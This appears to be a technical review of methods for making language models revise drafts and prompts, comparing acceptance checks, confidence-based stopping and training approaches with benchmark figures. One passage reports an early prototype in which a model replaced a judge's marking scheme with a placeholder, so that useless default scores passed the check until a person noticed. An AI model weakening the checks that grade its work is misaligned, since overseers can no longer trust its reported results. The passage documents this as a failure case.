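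In mathematics, asking for more detail worked far better than the other prompts. By the twelfth turn, Llama 3.1 8B got about 82% of the answers right when asked for more detail, 34% when told to "improve it", and at most 22% when told to try another method. The 82% is hard to believe for such a small model on such difficult problems, and the grader was also a language model, though it had the correct solutions. The ranking of the prompts is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

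### Rejecting revisions that fail a fixed check

A loop can save the best draft so far and replace it only when a new one passes a test. Darshan and Divekar tried this with a set of 100 summaries kept out of the revision process. The loop rejected new instructions if they increased the judge's average error on that set. This stopped the steep declines, but most versions of the loop still failed to improve on the original prompt.

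The quality of the saved draft also depends on the accuracy of the score used to select it. When Gemini revised tables, for example, keeping the version that its own judge scored highest was worse than keeping the first version.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that revises prompts for tasks such as reviewing contracts, and in which programs can overrule the LLM judge. Each proposed change first had to pass fixed checks, including a limit on the number of edits and a test that the output still had the required format. The judge then reviewed the change, but its approval could not override a failed check. Finally, the system tried the new prompt and kept it only if the total pass rate did not fall.

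In about 50 rounds, these controls rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. There was no comparison run without the controls, so their effect on the final prompts is unknown. Because the last test uses the total, it accepts a change that fixes one case and breaks another.

A fixed check can also accept a bad change. In an early prototype, a model replaced a judge's entire marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings in the expected format, so a program filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. Measured against the reference scores, those defaults happened to have a slightly lower average error than the judge's real ratings (0.92 instead of 0.96), so the system kept the useless prompt until a person noticed. A fixed check is reliable only if it measures the right thing and treats missing results as failures.

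### Stopping when the model is confident

Another way to protect a good answer is to stop before the next revision can damage it. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRefine, a system that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. CoRefine records how strongly the model favours particular next words as it writes. It condenses this record into 16 numbers, which a small neural network uses to choose whether to stop, recheck the reasoning or try a different approach.

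On competition mathematics, CoRefine averaged about 2.7 attempts per problem and was about as accurate as a majority vote among 512 separate attempts, with about 190 times fewer tokens (512 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 190). When it stopped with high confidence, its answer was right 92.6% of the time.

That figure does not show how often CoRefine reached a right answer, continued, and lost it. If CoRefine runs out of attempts, it returns the last answer rather than the one with the best confidence record. High confidence early in a solution was also misleading, because wrong solutions started out slightly more confident than right ones on average. Right solutions were more confident only in the later parts.

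This kind of stopping rule suits problems with a single right answer better than texts with several constraints, because an overall confidence measure does not show which constraint has failed. Even if a model is very confident in a 141-word kettle description, counting the words is a more useful check on its length.

### Training a model to revise or follow changing instructions

Training can reduce a model's need for outside controls. An early example is SCoRe, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. They used reinforcement learning on two successive attempts at the same problem, with a reward that favoured correcting a wrong answer and penalised changing a right one to a wrong one. They applied the method to mathematics and code, where an answer is either right or wrong.

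*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) trains models for conversations in which the user adds, changes and withdraws constraints. This matters for revision because a brief can change between drafts. A model may stop following a constraint that still applies, or keep following one the user has withdrawn, which the paper calls a relapse.

Varshney and Yadav first taught Llama 3.1 8B to keep a record of the current constraints and follow it. On familiar kinds of constraint, the model wrote the correct record in 92% of turns. But on a test that included new kinds, its relapse rate rose from 13.0% to 24.6%. Training the model to obey constraints had apparently also made it more likely to obey old ones. They then trained it on 931 pairs of its own responses. In most pairs, one response relapsed and the other followed the current constraints. The next table shows the result.

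| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Conversations with no mistake | Relapse rate | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | 13.0% | 72.5% | 40.0% |
| StateWise | 37.0% | 9.4% | 66.0% | 33.6% |
| Halfway between the two | 41.3% | 15.2% | 70.6% | 40.7% |

(Multi-IF is a test in which constraints accumulate over three turns and the user never withdraws any.)

StateWise raised conversation success by 8 to 19 points across the two models and several test conditions, but it lost about 6.5 points on both IFEval and Multi-IF. Averaging the parameters of the original and trained models recovered most of that loss and produced the best conversation score, but the relapse rate returned to roughly its starting level. Varshney and Yadav suggest adding general instructions to the training data, but they have not yet tried this.

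### What the tests measured

These methods are hard to rank because their tests have so little in common.

| Method | What was revised or tested | Main baseline | Was breakage counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCRIM | Answers with several constraints | One answer; Self-Refine | No |
| CRGC | Answers with several constraints | One answer; DeCRIM | No, only conflicts left at the end |
| Re5 | Answers with several constraints | The unrevised answer | No |
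| ProMiSe | Answers about documents | The first answer | Partly, as declines in a score |
| Separate or joint critiques | Instructions for a judge | The original instructions | Partly, as a score for each criterion |
| Fixed acceptance checks | Prompts for document and code review | None | Partly, as declines in the total |
| CoRefine | Mathematics answers | A vote among many answers | No |
| Targeted feedback | Ideas, code and mathematics | Vague feedback | No, only scores at each turn |
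| StateWise | Replies in a conversation | The untrained model | Forgotten and withdrawn constraints only |

The edit plan and the separate reviser for research reports have stronger evidence than most methods in this table, because Chen's team counted the broken criteria with and without each remedy. CRGC has the most promising result on conflicting constraints, but CRGC's explanation would be much more convincing with a count of the constraints DeCRIM broke.

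### A worked acceptance rule

For the 120-word kettle description, a loop can save the best version so far and compare each new one with it in three steps:

1. **Hard limit:** reject the new version if it has more than 120 words.
2. **No loss:** reject it if it lacks a fact that the saved version states.
3. **Improvement:** accept it if it states at least one more fact than the saved version. Otherwise, reject it.

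A program can apply all three steps if it looks for the actual figures, such as "1.1 kilograms", and not just the word "weight".

Suppose draft 0 lacked the weight and the guarantee. In the table, revisions 1 and 2 come from the original example, and the last three rows are alternative attempts to improve revision 2.

| Version | Words | Facts missing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 0 | 96 | Weight, guarantee | Saved as the starting point |
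| Revision 1 | 141 | None | Rejected: too long |
| Revision 2 | 118 | Guarantee | Accepted: adds the weight and loses nothing |
| 3a: add "It comes with a two-year guarantee." | 124 | None | Rejected: too long |
| 3b: replace the weight with the guarantee | 118 | Weight | Rejected: loses a fact |
| 3c: cut ten words of padding | 108 | Guarantee | Rejected: no new fact |

The rule blocks the swap in 3b, which a comparison of totals would treat as a tie. But it also rejects 3c, the edit that would make room for the guarantee, and so it gets stuck. Adding the six-word sentence to 3c would give a 114-word text with all five facts.

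This problem has two easy fixes. The feedback can list both changes for a single revision, or the rule can accept a shorter version with the same facts, but only when a missing fact does not fit. Without that restriction, the loop could cut everything that makes the description pleasant to read.

The loop can also get stuck earlier if it returns to draft 0 after every rejection. Revision 2 came from revision 1, which the rule had rejected, so such a loop might keep producing the same 141-word text and never reach revision 2. It is safer to let the model continue from a rejected version for a round or two while saving the best accepted version.

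The result also depends on which facts draft 0 contains. If draft 0 had lacked the weight and the power instead, the rule would have rejected revision 2 for losing the guarantee, even though revision 2 stated four facts and draft 0 only three. If the lawyers' 130-word warning made it impossible to meet every requirement, the loop should stop after a few rejections and ask a person which requirement to change.

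For long reports, the no-loss step is probably too strict. When research agents received a content request, they broke an average of 31% of the criteria they had already covered. At that rate, if each criterion broke independently, only about 1% of revisions would keep all 12 covered criteria (0.69¹²). A judge that wrongly marked each criterion as lost 5% of the time would also reject 46% of revisions that broke nothing (1 − 0.95¹²). A more practical rule would allow no losses on a few essential criteria, recheck any apparent loss before rejecting the revision, and accept small losses elsewhere if the gains are worth more to the reader.
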